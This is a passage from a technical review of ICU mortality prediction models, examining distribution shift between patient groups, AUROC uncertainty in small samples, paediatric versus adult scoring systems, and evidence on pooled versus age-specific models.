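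They recommend two benchmarks for telling these cases apart. The model-based AUROC is the value the model would reach if all its predicted risks were right. The analyst calculates it on artificial outcomes drawn many times from those risks. The refitted AUROC is the value after re-estimating the weights on the new patients, and it approximates the best the same variables could do there. In the simulation where the AUROC stayed at 0.92, the model-based value was 0.96, and the gap exposed the wrong weight. The refitted value was also 0.92, since re-estimating a single weight can't change the order of the patients.

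Nieboer and colleagues then took a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial that supplied its weights, and tested it on 14 other studies. Two of these gave nearly the same disappointing result for opposite reasons:

| Study | AUROC | Model-based AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SAP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

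In SLIN, the patients were more alike, and no reweighting of the three variables would have helped. In SAP, the weights were wrong, so only the SAP result supports the premise that transferred models lose accuracy.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, considered six patterns of difference between groups, including covariate, prevalence and concept shift. Even the best possible prediction does not guarantee equal performance across groups under any of them. As a control, they propose reweighting the whole population until its mix of inputs matches the group's, then comparing the model's score on the reweighted patients with its score in the group itself. If the two scores agree, the group's mix of inputs explains why its result differs from the overall one.

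A badly fitted model can pass the control, as they point out. A straight line through V-shaped temperature data is just as wrong for a cold medical patient as for a cold surgical one, so the control would attribute the whole difference to the mix of patients. The control is also uninformative for groups that don't overlap. If the inputs include age, reweighting a mixed population to match its newborns leaves only the newborns, so the two scores agree whatever the model does.

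### The same patients, scored by three models

A direct way around the problem is to hold the test patients fixed and change the model. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets for studying distribution shift, illustrates the reasoning with a task of finding heads of wheat in photographs, where the training images come from Europe and the test images from elsewhere. A model that does worse on the new images may have learned the wrong things, or the new fields may be more crowded and harder to read. On the same test images, a model trained on a mixture that included images from the test regions reached 63.3% accuracy, against 49.6% for the model trained only on European images, so the difficulty of the images does not explain that gap.

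For an ICU group the comparison needs three models, each scored on the same held-out patients from the target group.

- If the group-specific model beats the transferred model, transfer costs accuracy, which is the second premise of the case against pooled models.
- If the pooled model beats the transferred model, adding target patients to the training data recovers some of that loss.
- If the group-specific model beats the pooled model, the fourth premise holds for this group, and the size of the gap measures what pooling costs.

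Checking calibration partly tests the third premise without a comparison model, because an O/E ratio of 0.35 in one group clearly shows that the pooled model is failing there.

A pooled model may outperform a group-specific one only because it has more training data, for example 20,000 patients instead of 1,000. *WILDS* keeps the training set about the same size by replacing some training examples with examples from the test distribution. A careful study reports a comparison at equal sizes, which isolates the effect of the shift, and one using all the available data, which shows which model a hospital should use now.

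Sometimes no model closes the accuracy gap between groups. *WILDS* examined models that predict, from records of police stops in New York, whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Accuracy differed widely between racial groups, and training models specifically on the worst-served groups didn't reduce the differences. *WILDS* suggests that the records for those groups may be noisier.

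Pfohl and colleagues find that, with unlimited data, the best pooled model without a group label predicts as well as the best group-specific models if a patient's group can be inferred from the inputs alone. In principle, this counts against the last two premises for newborns and adults. But in an experiment predicting income from US census records, a pooled model with race as an input remained miscalibrated for one small group, and separate models for each group reduced the error. They suggest that the pooled model was trained on too few people from that group. The experiment gives the last two premises some support, though from outside medicine.

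### How few deaths a small group contains

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the standard error of an AUROC, its typical error from the chance selection of patients. With A for the AUROC, n_D for the number of deaths and n_S for the number of survivors:

SE = √{ [A(1 − A) + (n_D − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_S − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_D × n_S) }

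Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen patients who died both outrank a randomly chosen survivor, and Q₂ the probability that one patient who died outranks two survivors. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For a true AUROC of 0.85 and a death rate of 5%, the formula gives:

| Test patients | Deaths | Standard error | Approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
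| 200 | 10 | 0.077 | ±0.15 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.034 | ±0.07 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.011 | ±0.02 |

When survivors far outnumber deaths, the formula simplifies to about 0.24/√n_D at this AUROC. The error then depends only on the number of deaths, so halving it takes four times as many. A cardiac surgery unit with 1,000 patients a year and a death rate of 4.9% has 49 deaths. If its developers set aside a fifth of the patients for testing, the test set contains about ten deaths, and an AUROC of 0.85 is barely distinguishable from one of 0.70.

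Differences between groups are even harder to detect, because each group's AUROC has its own error. Hanley and McNeil calculate that to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90, a study needs 176 deaths and 176 survivors for each. Two models are much easier to compare if both score the same patients. Hanley and McNeil's follow-up, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), explains that the two AUROCs then tend to err in the same direction, so the shared error cancels from the difference. With 50 deaths among 1,000 patients and two models with AUROCs near 0.85, the standard error of the difference is 0.049 if the models score separate sets of patients, and 0.022 if they score the same patients and the two estimates have a correlation of 0.8.

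Detecting a large calibration error takes far fewer deaths than measuring how well a model ranks patients. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the variance of the calibration intercept as approximately 1/Σp(1 − p), summed over the patients' risks. The intercept for group A above is then −1.39 ± 0.30. With a fifth of the patients and ten deaths, it would be −1.39 ± 0.68, still clearly below zero. A small unit can therefore learn that a borrowed model's risks are several times too high long before it can usefully assess the model's ranking.

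An audit that finds no disparity in a small group is weak evidence that none exists. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of tools that check clinical models for unequal performance, lists three reasons an audit may find no disparity, all of which produce the same printed output: there is none, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect one.

### Dividing a loss among its causes

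When a model does worse in a new group, the next step is to find out why. The most detailed attempt on ICU data is the eICU experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which transferred a mortality model from Midwestern to Southern hospitals. Their method has three steps.

The first step is to draw a causal diagram, which for the ICU data contains age, demographics, whether the admission was for planned surgery, vital signs, laboratory tests and death. The diagram splits the joint distribution of these variables into pieces, such as the distribution of age, or of vital signs given the variables that influence them. Each piece may differ between the two regions.

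Second, they estimate how the model would perform if only some of the pieces changed. No such patient group exists, so they reweight the Midwestern patients. To change age alone, they train a classifier to tell Southern from Midwestern patients by age, and give more weight to patients whose ages are more common in the South. To change vital signs given age and demographics, they compute the weights by comparing a classifier that uses all three with one that uses only age and demographics.

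Third, they split the loss using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Suppose that changing age alone would raise the Brier score by 0.01, changing everything else alone would raise it by 0.02, and changing both would raise it by 0.04. Age adds 0.01 if it changes first and 0.02 if it changes last, so its share is the average, 0.015. Everything else gets 0.025, and the two shares add up to the full 0.04.

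In the case study, the Midwestern hospitals supplied 10,056 patients and the Southern ones 7,836. Half of each set was used for training and half for evaluation. To imitate a hospital with little data of its own, Zhang and colleagues gave the method only 250 Southern patients. Earlier work had found only limited losses in this setting, which is evidence against the second premise for regions. They therefore made the problem harder by keeping 67% of the Midwestern training records and picking patients under 63, the median age, at five times the rate of older ones. Age accounted for 0.0108 of the 0.0366 rise in Brier score. Because the age gap was partly artificial, this result shows that the method can find a known cause, but it doesn't estimate how much age differences affect performance in ordinary practice.

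The 0.0366 also comes from comparing different patients. Older patients' risks tend to lie nearer 50%, where even a perfect model has a higher Brier score, so part of the gap attributed to age might remain whatever data the model is trained on. Stronger evidence comes from adding older Midwestern patients to the training data, which shrank the gap between the regions by 36.6%. The new model also beat one retrained on the merged data of both regions and one trained only on the Southern sample. So with 250 patients, the group-specific model did worse, contrary to the fourth premise.

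The estimated shares are rough when samples are small. On simulated data with known answers, the typical error with 200 samples was about as large as the larger of the two shares Zhang and colleagues were estimating. The method also assumes that the diagram is right and that the data include every relevant variable, which is doubtful for ICU records.

### What reporting guidance asks for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the current reporting standard for papers on clinical prediction models. Its 27-item checklist replaced a 2015 version. Under the checklist, authors should report performance with confidence intervals, including for "any key subgroups", such as sociodemographic groups. They should also state the number of patients and outcome events in each analysis, compare the development and evaluation data, and describe any recalibration for particular groups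 or settings.

Age fits the checklist's example of a subgroup, but the checklist covers type of unit less clearly. It requires authors to report variation between clusters of patients, such as hospitals, only if they examined it. A companion guide, *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, warns that performance can vary with the outcome rate in each cluster. It cites a coronary disease model that overestimates risk by substantially different amounts in different settings.

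Collins and colleagues say that the checklist covers reporting and doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. It doesn't require comparison with a group-specific model, so a paper can meet every item without testing the fourth premise. The event counts are still useful. If a paper gives the deaths and survivors in each group but no confidence interval, a reader can calculate the standard error of the AUROC with Hanley and McNeil's formula.

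## How children differ from adults, and how paediatric models handle it

Children differ from adults in their normal readings, in the illnesses that bring them into intensive care and in how often they die there. These differences support the first premise of the case against pooled models, that patient groups differ. Far fewer studies have tested whether the differences make a model fail, and most of those did not train a pooled model.

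### Normal readings by age

Fleming, Thompson and colleagues (2011), in *Normal ranges of heart rate and respiratory rate in children*, combined 69 studies of healthy children, with heart rates for 143,346 children and breathing rates for 3,881. The median heart rate is 127 beats a minute at birth, rises to 145 at about one month and falls to 113 by the age of two. The median breathing rate falls from 44 breaths a minute at birth to 26 at two and keeps falling until early adolescence. A resting adult has a heart rate of 60 to 100 beats a minute and takes 12 to 20 breaths. Systolic blood pressure is normally around 70 to 75 mmHg in newborns and rises through childhood towards the adult 120.

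If a hospital scored a one-month-old with SAPS II, a heart rate of 145 would add 4 points and a systolic pressure of 85 another 5, although both are normal at that age. If the baby's real problems added 30 points, these nine would raise the predicted risk of death from 10.6% to 23.0%. Adult scores avoid this error by excluding children. SAPS II covers patients aged 18 and over and APACHE IV those aged 16 and over, so neither was developed with data that could be used to set point values for babies.

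Normal ranges for children's vital signs are uncertain. Fleming and colleagues found that their figures differed widely from the ranges in international resuscitation guidelines. One set of guidelines put the upper limit of normal breathing for infants at 40 breaths a minute, which is roughly the median, so about half of healthy infants would count as breathing too fast. Another put the upper limit for heart rate between the ages of two and ten at 140 beats a minute, so for most of those ages a child's heart could beat faster than 99% of healthy children's and still count as normal. The ranges also depend on the reference population. *Pediatric Vital Sign Distribution Derived From a Multi-Centered Emergency Department Database* reports a median heart rate for infants 9 to 16 beats a minute higher than an earlier published set.

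### Illnesses and death rates

*The criticality Index-mortality* (Patel, Trujillo-Rivera and colleagues, 2022) describes 8,399 admissions to the paediatric and cardiac ICUs of Children's National Hospital in Washington. Of these, 57% involved a respiratory problem, 26% a neurological problem and 24% a congenital disease, and many children had more than one. Half the patients were younger than about three. Newborns go to neonatal units mostly because of premature birth, breathing trouble, infection or malformations.

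Chronic diseases of later life are more common in adults than in children. *Combining adult with pediatric patient data* (Sabharwal, Hurst and colleagues, 2022) compared adults and children who had elective surgery at Duke University's hospitals. High blood pressure was present in 45.0% of the adults and 5.4% of the children, and coronary artery disease in 11.6% of the adults and one child.

The same treatment can indicate a different risk of death in children than in adults because their illnesses differ. In the Washington units, 37% of children received positive-pressure breathing support, by tube or mask, and 7.6% of those children died. Mortality among adults on ventilators is usually several times higher. A common reason for breathing support in infants is bronchiolitis, a viral lung infection that few of them die from.

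Death rates don't differ consistently between children and adults. *Domain Adaptation Using Convolutional Autoencoder and Gradient Boosting for Adverse Events Prediction*, a study of adults in Boston and children in Atlanta, gives the average for US adult ICUs as 8 to 10%. In Washington, 3.7% of the children died in hospital. But Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *A deep learning model for real-time mortality prediction in critically ill children*, recorded deaths in 15.3% of children's admissions to one Seoul ICU and 9.6% at another. A single prevalence correction for all children would therefore be wrong in most of these units.

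| Difference between children and adults | Kind of shift |
|---|---|
| Normal heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure | Concept shift if the model lacks age; covariate shift with almost no overlap if it has age |
| Illnesses | Covariate shift if the diagnosis is an input; concept shift if it is not |
| Death rate | Partly prevalence shift, but the children who die also have different illnesses from the adults who die |
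| Birth weight, weeks of gestation and other inputs that only babies' records contain | Measurement shift |

### How paediatric scores encode age

Paediatric scores deal with age in three ways. One is to score each age band separately. PRISM IV, the fourth Pediatric Risk of Mortality score, has separate points tables for newborns, infants, children and adolescents. Systolic pressure adds points once it falls to 55 mmHg in a newborn or 85 mmHg in an adolescent, and heart rate adds points once it rises to 215 beats per minute in a newborn or 145 in an adolescent.

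The second way is to keep an adult score's structure and change its cut-offs. SOFA, the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, gives adults up to four points for failure in each of six organ systems. Its paediatric version, pSOFA, uses different cut-offs for each age band for blood pressure and for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. The Phoenix criteria of 2024 define sepsis in children as a suspected infection plus at least two points for failing organs, and they also set blood pressure cut-offs by age band.

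| Age | pSOFA: first point if mean arterial pressure is below (mmHg) | Phoenix: first point if it is at or below (mmHg) | pSOFA: first point if creatinine is at least (mg/dL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 month | 46 | 30 | 0.8 |
| 1–11 months | 55 | 38 | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 60 | 43 | 0.4 |
| 2–4 years | 62 | 44 | 0.6 |
| 5–11 years | 65 | 48 | 0.7 |
| 12–17 years | 67 | 51 | 1.0 |

In adults, SOFA gives the first point for mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg, and the first point for creatinine from 1.2 mg/dL. The creatinine column falls and then rises with age, starting high because a newborn's blood still carries some of the mother's creatinine. A model with a single straight-line term for age can't reproduce that pattern, or the peak in heart rate at one month. The two blood pressure columns also differ a great deal. A three-month-old with a mean pressure of 45 mmHg scores a point in pSOFA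 and none in Phoenix, so a cut-off depends on both age and how abnormal the score's designers wanted a reading to be before it counts.

The third way is to choose variables that need little adjustment. PIM3, the third Paediatric Index of Mortality, has no term for age. It uses facts from the first hour of the stay, such as whether the pupils react to light, whether the child is on a ventilator, whether the admission was planned, and whether the diagnosis carries a high risk. However, it also includes systolic blood pressure (SBP) without correcting it for age. The formula adds −0.0431 × SBP + 0.1716 × SBP²/1000 to the log-odds of death, so predicted risk is lowest at about 126 mmHg. A newborn with a normal 75 mmHg therefore has 1.5 times the predicted odds of a teenager at 120 mmHg with otherwise identical findings. Some of that difference may be real, because young babies may be at greater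 risk than teenagers, and blood pressure then stands in for the missing age. But the formula cannot distinguish a healthy low pressure in a baby from a dangerous one in a teenager.

### Standardizing readings for age

Machine-learning models often recode readings against the age norm, usually as a z-score:

z = (reading − average at that age) / standard deviation at that age

If the standard deviation of heart rate were 15 beats per minute at both ages, a rate of 145 would have a z-score of 0 at one month and (145 − 113)/15 = 2.1 at two years. Z-scores change gradually with age instead of jumping when a child moves into a new age band.

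Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a machine learning model for predicting pediatric mortality*, converted blood pressure, heart rate and other readings whose normal range changes with age to age-based z-scores. They took the averages from their own ICU patients, so a z-score of 0 meant typical for a sick child, whereas with norms like Fleming and colleagues' it would mean typical for a healthy child. Either reference works if a hospital uses the same one for training and prediction. If the hospital switches to a reference with average heart rates 10 beats per minute higher, every child's heart-rate z-score drops by about 0.7, a measurement shift caused by the hospital's own change.

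The recoding removes the concept shift between ages only if a reading two standard deviations above normal carries the same risk at every age, which may not be true. A child's normal values also depend on more than age. *Machine Learning-Based Systems for the Anticipation of Adverse Events* (Garcia-Canadilla, Isabel-Roquero and colleagues, 2022) describes a traffic-light system for children after heart surgery at a Barcelona hospital. Its rules for six vital signs depend on age and on whether the child's heart defect sends oxygen-poor blood round the body. Children with such defects can have low oxygen readings even when they are doing well.

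### Models trained on children

Lee and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, on 1,949 paediatric ICU stays at three Korean hospitals and tested it on 647 at a fourth. It uses the first hour's data to predict death within 72 hours. Kim and colleagues trained PROMPT, a neural network that uses age, weight and 24 hours of seven vital signs, on 1,977 admissions at one Seoul hospital and tested it on 364 at another. Patel and colleagues' Criticality Index-Mortality, also a neural network, recalculates a child's risk every three hours from vital signs, laboratory tests, drugs and ventilator use.

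*Dynamic mortality prediction in critically Ill children during interhospital transports to PICUs* (Huo, Booth and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts death within 30 days for children whom a London team moved by ambulance to a paediatric ICU. Of 6,470 journeys, 1,242 had usable data. The model is also called PROMPT, but it is unrelated to the other model of that name.

| Model | Test | AUROC | AUROC of PIM3 on the same task |
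|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Fourth hospital, 24 deaths within 72 hours | 0.906 | 0.845 |
| PROMPT, Kim and colleagues | Second hospital, 6 hours before death | 0.922 | 0.881 |
| The same | Second hospital, 48 hours before death | 0.849 | 0.876 |
| Criticality Index-Mortality, Patel and colleagues | Held-out children, same hospital | 0.851 | Not reported |
| PROMPT, Huo and colleagues | Held-out journeys | 0.83 | 0.71 |

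These gains over PIM3 are less certain than they look. Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.906 with a confidence interval of 0.900 to 0.912, but the interval reflects only the variation between five versions of the model. With 24 deaths, Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of 0.041, or a margin of about ±0.08. If the errors of the two models have a correlation of 0.8, the lead over PIM3 is about two standard errors. Kim and colleagues' model clearly beat PIM3 at the hospital whose data trained it, but at the second hospital it was behind 48 hours before death and level at 60 hours (0.881 against 0.876). They also compared the last days of children who died with randomly chosen days of survivors, but clinicians would not know which days are a child's last. Huo and colleagues' model uses the PIM3 score as an input, so its lead measures what monitoring during the journey adds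 to PIM3.

PIM3's AUROC ranged from 0.71 among the London ambulance patients to 0.892 in Lee and colleagues' three training hospitals. AUROC varied more with the choice of children than with the choice of model. None of the four studies tested whether group-specific models do better than pooled ones, because none trained a model on adults and children together. None compared its model with an adult score, even for the 16- and 17-year-olds whom APACHE IV also covers.

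Most of these models don't cover all children either. Lee, Patel and colleagues left out neonatal units. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, left out both the neonatal and the cardiac unit because staff there work differently. In *Comparing machine learning techniques for neonatal mortality prediction*, Sullivan, Moreira and colleagues had five teams led by newborn specialists compete to model deaths in neonatal ICUs alone. There is some reason for this caution, since Garcia-Canadilla and colleagues cite work in which the same models performed very differently in two ICUs of one children's hospital. But TechTarget reports that pCREST, which predicts deterioration for children both on wards and in ICUs, did as well as or better than models trained for one unit. That counts against the fourth premise, though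 the groups of children here are defined by unit.

Developers have recently begun to build foundation models for children, which are large models that learn general patterns from unlabelled records before being adapted to a task. *TEDDY* (2026), which learns from diagnosis codes, notes that almost every generative model of health records has learned from adults or mixed ages, and that one prominent model excluded children because their care differs too much. *PedsFM* (2026) learned from 65,228 stays at three US hospitals, all of which included time in a paediatric ICU. It uses exact measurements, whereas many earlier models sort them into bins, and a bin such as "heart rate 120 to 140" means different things at different ages. Its training set is about eight times the size of the Washington cohort but small beside adult collections. *TEDDY* points out that individual children's hospitals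 can't keep enlarging their datasets as developers of adult models have, which is the practical case for borrowing from adult data.

### Borrowing from adults

The Atlanta study tried to borrow in this way. It had 32,331 adult ICU records from MIMIC-II, with a death rate of 7.2%, and 5,739 records from the paediatric, neonatal and cardiac units of Children's Healthcare of Atlanta. The two databases name their variables differently, and the researchers could not match them. They therefore compressed each dataset separately into a short list of numeric features, trained a classifier on the adult features, and continued its training on the children's. They predicted children's deaths in three ways, using gradient-boosted trees each time:

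| Training | AUROC in children |
|---|---|
| Children's original variables | 0.957 |
| Children's compressed features | 0.749 |
| Children's compressed features, after training on adults | 0.864 |

The compression reduced performance, and training on adults first recovered 55% of the drop. The model trained on children alone still performed better. This appears to support the fourth premise, but the models differed in how they represented the data as well as in which patients they were trained on. A fair test would have also trained the model with the original variables on the adults' records.

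The 0.957 also looks inflated, because the children's variables included diagnosis codes and totals for the whole stay. The second most important input was diagnosis code V49.86, which in the coding system of the time means a do-not-resuscitate order. Doctors write one when they already expect that a patient may die. The 0.864 also needs caution, because the results table lists the same average and standard deviation for gradient boosting and random forests to five decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

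Lemmon, Guo and colleagues (2023) got a more encouraging result in *Self-supervised machine learning using adult inpatient data produces effective models*. Their model first learned from unlabelled adult inpatient records how diagnoses, tests and treatments occur together. They then tested it on 11 outcomes in children aged 29 days to 18 years. Its average AUROC was 0.902, against 0.868 for logistic regressions trained on children, a difference of 0.034 (confidence interval 0.014 to 0.057).

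So adult records can be useful for children, which weakens the second premise. However, the comparison varied the method as well as the training patients, and a self-supervised model trained on children might have done better still. The patients were in ordinary wards as well as ICUs, so the result may not hold for children whose vital signs are already far from normal.

Models trained on adults do worse on children when used without adjustment, at least in medical imaging. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained eight image models on adult chest X-rays and tested them on children's. The average AUROC over five findings was about 0.92 in adults and 0.78 in children, and every model lost more than 0.10. This supports the second premise outside intensive care, but the size of the loss is uncertain because three radiologists labelled each adult training image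 and only one labelled each child's. Without a model trained on children, we also can't tell how much of the drop comes from children's X-rays being harder to read.

Some papers report a transfer problem without testing an adult model on children. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026) concludes that performance does not carry over directly from adults to children, based on a comparison of models trained on children with published results for adults. Doctors switched children from intravenous to oral antibiotics in 0.3 to 1.0% of cases, compared with 3.0% for adults. This prevalence shift lowers the share of alerts that are correct, even when the AUROC is high. Apart from work on patients with respiratory failure, direct adult-to-child tests of ICU mortality models are scarce.

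### Devices labelled for children

Hospitals use models built for adults on children, often without knowing it. Once the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a medical device that contains AI, doctors may use it on patients outside its label. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) reports a study in which 4.4% of the AI devices on the US market had a label for children. Nearly 60% of intended-use statements had no information about patients' age. The median review took 162 days for children's devices and 134 days for others, which gives companies another small reason to leave children out.

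In an earlier count, reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Only 20% of AI devices for children used pediatric data to train*, 149 of 876 devices (17%) were explicitly labelled for use in children. The gap between 17% and 4.4% is too large to come from new devices alone, so the two studies probably defined a paediatric label differently. Developers reported using children's data for only 19% of the 149, about 28 devices, so a label for children is weak evidence that the model was trained on their data. These counts cover all AI devices, most of them for radiology, and do not measure how accurate the devices are in children.

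### A pooled model tested on children

Unlike the other studies, Sabharwal and colleagues compared models trained on all ages with models trained only on children. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Duke had built one tool for all ages to predict which elective surgery patients would need an ICU bed or a ventilator. Sabharwal's team later trained the same kinds of model on 27,182 patients of all ages and on the 1,815 children among them, and tested both sets of models on the same 894 other children.

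| Model | ICU admission: pooled | ICU admission: children only | Ventilator: pooled | Ventilator: children only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.942 | 0.945 | 0.862 | 0.851 |
| Logistic regression (LASSO) | 0.911 | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.860 |
| The same, with age × variable terms | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.838 | 0.860 |

LASSO is a form of logistic regression that drops weak variables. Pooling lowered its AUROC by 0.019 and 0.039, and both losses were statistically significant. Adding terms that let each variable's weight change with age recovered part of the loss. The random forest, whose trees can split on age first, had no detectable loss. Concept shift between known groups should produce this pattern. The adult data also contributed little, since the pooled forest had 15 times as many training patients as the one trained on children and did no better.

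The pooled forest has a fault that AUROC does not measure. The researchers used the training data to set the cut-off for Duke's "high risk" category, aiming for a group in which half the patients would go on to need a ventilator. Only 36% of the children whom the pooled forest placed in that category needed one, compared with 46% for the forest trained on children. The pooled forest's training patients were nearly all adults, so its cut-off suited adults. A hospital could fix this by setting the cut-off on data from children, without training a second model.

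The evidence therefore supports separate paediatric models for points scores and plain logistic regressions, and the third and fourth premises hold for them. For tree-based methods, it supports a shared model, provided that the training data include children, the inputs include age or age-standardized readings, and the hospital sets cut-offs and checks calibration on children. The conclusion about tree-based models is tentative because it rests mainly on one hospital system and on outcomes other than death. The inputs were also facts known before surgery, not the vital signs in which children and adults differ most. The case for sharing is weakest for newborns, because their normal values change within weeks, their records contain variables that no adult's has, and the Duke children were eight years old on average. A separate model remains the sensible default for newborns.

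## Moving a model from one age group to another

Researchers who introduce new methods for hospital records often claim that a model built on patients of one age does badly on patients of another. In *Variational Recurrent Adversarial Deep Domain Adaptation*, Purushotham, Carvalho and colleagues (2017) wrote without qualification that such models "perform poorly on other age groups" because the inputs have different distributions across the groups (covariate shift). This claim is the second premise of the case against pooled models. The papers they cite don't test it, and the experiments that do give mixed results.

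### Where the claim comes from

They cite three papers, all from 2004, two of which concern the cost of health care. Alemayehu and Warner (2004) estimated how health care spending is spread over a typical lifetime. They combined insurance claims from 3.75 million members of Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan with surveys and death records, and simulated the spending with life tables, which give the chance of surviving each year of age. *A longitudinal study of the effects of age and time to death* (Seshamani and Gray, 2004) used 29 years of English hospital cost data. Costs rose tenfold between five years before death and the last year of life, but by only 30% between the ages of 65 and 85.

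In *Morphological classification of brains via high-dimensional shape transformations and machine learning methods*, Lao, Shen and colleagues (2004) turned each brain scan into a detailed description of the brain's shape. They then used a support vector machine, a type of classifier, to find differences between populations.

None of the three papers trained a clinical risk model on one age group and tested it on another. At most they show that age groups differ, which is the first premise. Seshamani and Gray found that closeness to death affected hospital costs far more than age did, which suggests that age is a crude way to group patients. Alves and colleagues nevertheless repeated the claim in a 2018 paper on ICU mortality, citing one of the cost papers.

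Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021) make a similar leap in *Adversarial Sample Enhanced Domain Adaptation*. They write that models trained on different patient groups generalize poorly, and illustrate why with two medical findings. Weight in midlife is more closely associated with midlife blood pressure than weight at age 20 is, and women in hospital with a heart attack die more often than men of the same age. The difference between men and women could cause concept shift in a model without sex as an input, but neither finding comes from a test of a model.

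### Respiratory failure in adults and children

Purushotham and colleagues' own experiment is better evidence than the studies they cite. They collected records of patients with acute hypoxemic respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot supply the blood with enough oxygen. The adults came from MIMIC-III and the 398 children from a paediatric ICU in Los Angeles. Each record had 20 daily measurements, such as blood pH and oxygen pressure, from the first four days. The models predicted death in hospital, which occurred in 13.8% of the adults and 20.1% of the children.

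The study divided the adults into four age bands, trained each model on one band and tested it on another. It also tested models from each adult band on the children. It transferred some models, such as logistic regression, unchanged. Its new method, VRADA, adapts the model by training on the source band's records and outcomes and on the target group's records without outcomes, so that the network represents both groups in a similar way. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the source bands.

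| Target group | Patients | Logistic regression, transferred | VRADA, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 20–45 | 508 | 0.527–0.624 | 0.616–0.656 |
| Ages 46–65 | 1,888 | 0.627–0.681 | 0.724–0.782 |
| Ages 66–85 | 2,394 | 0.585–0.689 | 0.738–0.777 |
| Over 85 | 437 | 0.565–0.682 | 0.719–0.775 |
| Children, 0–19 | 398 | 0.500–0.565 | 0.631–0.639 |

The transferred models did badly, but the experiment cannot show that the change of age was the reason. The main results include no model trained on the target group and no pooled model. A logistic regression trained on patients aged 20 to 45 might also have scored about 0.6 on other patients of that age, because people with the same severe illness are hard to rank by risk of death.

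The unadapted models also seem to have been weak in general. An ordinary neural network averaged 0.543 over the 12 moves between adult bands, well below logistic regression's 0.618. An older adaptation method averaged 0.544, so adaptation did not reliably help either. SAPS II reached 0.858 on general ICU patients in France. The network was tested on a narrower group of patients, but since it scored barely above chance with four days of blood tests, it had probably learned little even about its own source band.

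VRADA's reported scores are somewhat inflated. Purushotham and colleagues trained it in three ways, and their main table lists the best of the three test results for each pair of adult age bands. Those results average 0.725, while the standard version alone averages 0.697. That is about the same as a recurrent network that uses the older adaptation method (0.695), though still better than logistic regression.

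The results in children are the least certain. The researchers set aside 15% of each target group for testing, so the test set had about 60 children and 12 deaths. The standard error of an AUROC is then about 0.09, which gives a margin of error of nearly ±0.19. A logistic regression that scored 0.52 could have a true AUROC of 0.65. One of the logistic regressions scored exactly 0.500, which suggests that it predicted the same risk for every child.

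The adults were treated in Boston and the children in Los Angeles, so differences in equipment, treatment and record keeping would lower the scores even if children and adults with respiratory failure had identical risks. The experiment is therefore compatible with the second premise for children but adds little support to it.

### Four adult age bands in Boston and Amsterdam

Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Zhang (2022), in *Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Time Series*, repeated the age experiment with the same four adult age bands but far more patients. They used 49,351 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, where 10.0% of patients died, and 19,840 from AmsterdamUMCdb, where 8.6% died. Their convolutional neural networks received up to 48 hours of 41 laboratory tests and vital signs. From the fourth hour of the stay onwards, the networks predicted whether the patient would die in the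 ICU.

The paper's purpose was to introduce an adaptation method, CLUDA, but its unadapted networks are the more useful evidence about transfer. In Boston their AUROCs were as follows:

| Trained on | Tested on 20–45 | Tested on 46–65 | Tested on 66–85 | Tested on over 85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–45 | – | 0.744 | 0.685 | 0.617 |
| 46–65 | 0.818 | – | 0.790 | 0.696 |
| 66–85 | 0.787 | 0.833 | – | 0.751 |
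| Over 85 | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.736 | – |

The scores in each column come from the same test patients, so they are directly comparable. For patients over 85, a network trained on ages 66 to 85 scored 0.751, while one trained on ages 20 to 45 scored 0.617. Training on much younger patients was clearly worse than training on slightly younger ones, which supports the second premise.

The age of the training group mattered much less when the networks were tested on patients aged 20 to 45. The three networks scored within 0.035 of one another, and the one trained on patients over 85 did about as well as the one trained on ages 66 to 85. The differences between the sickest very old patients and the others seem to be useful for prediction in the young as well.

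The gap between source bands may partly reflect the amount of training data in each. The 20–45 band was the worst source for every target, and young patients are fewer and less likely to die. Among the respiratory failure patients in MIMIC-III, 508 were in this band and 2,394 were aged 66 to 85. Ozyurt and colleagues did not give every network the same number of deaths, which a fair test of age alone would require.

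A bigger problem is that the table's diagonal is empty, because the paper does not report how a network trained on one age band performs on other patients from the same band in the same hospital. If a network trained on patients over 85 would also have scored 0.75 on them, using the 66–85 model for that group loses no performance, but if it would have scored 0.85, the loss is large. The table shows that some source bands are better than others, but not how much worse the best one is than training on the target band itself.

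The networks also did not use age as an input, although nearly every severity score does. Patients aged 30 and 90 with the same readings therefore got the same prediction, so any difference in their risks was concept shift. Adding age would not have helped much in this design, since a network trained on ages 20 to 45 would have had to extrapolate to 90. It could help a pooled model considerably.

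The results in Amsterdam were different:

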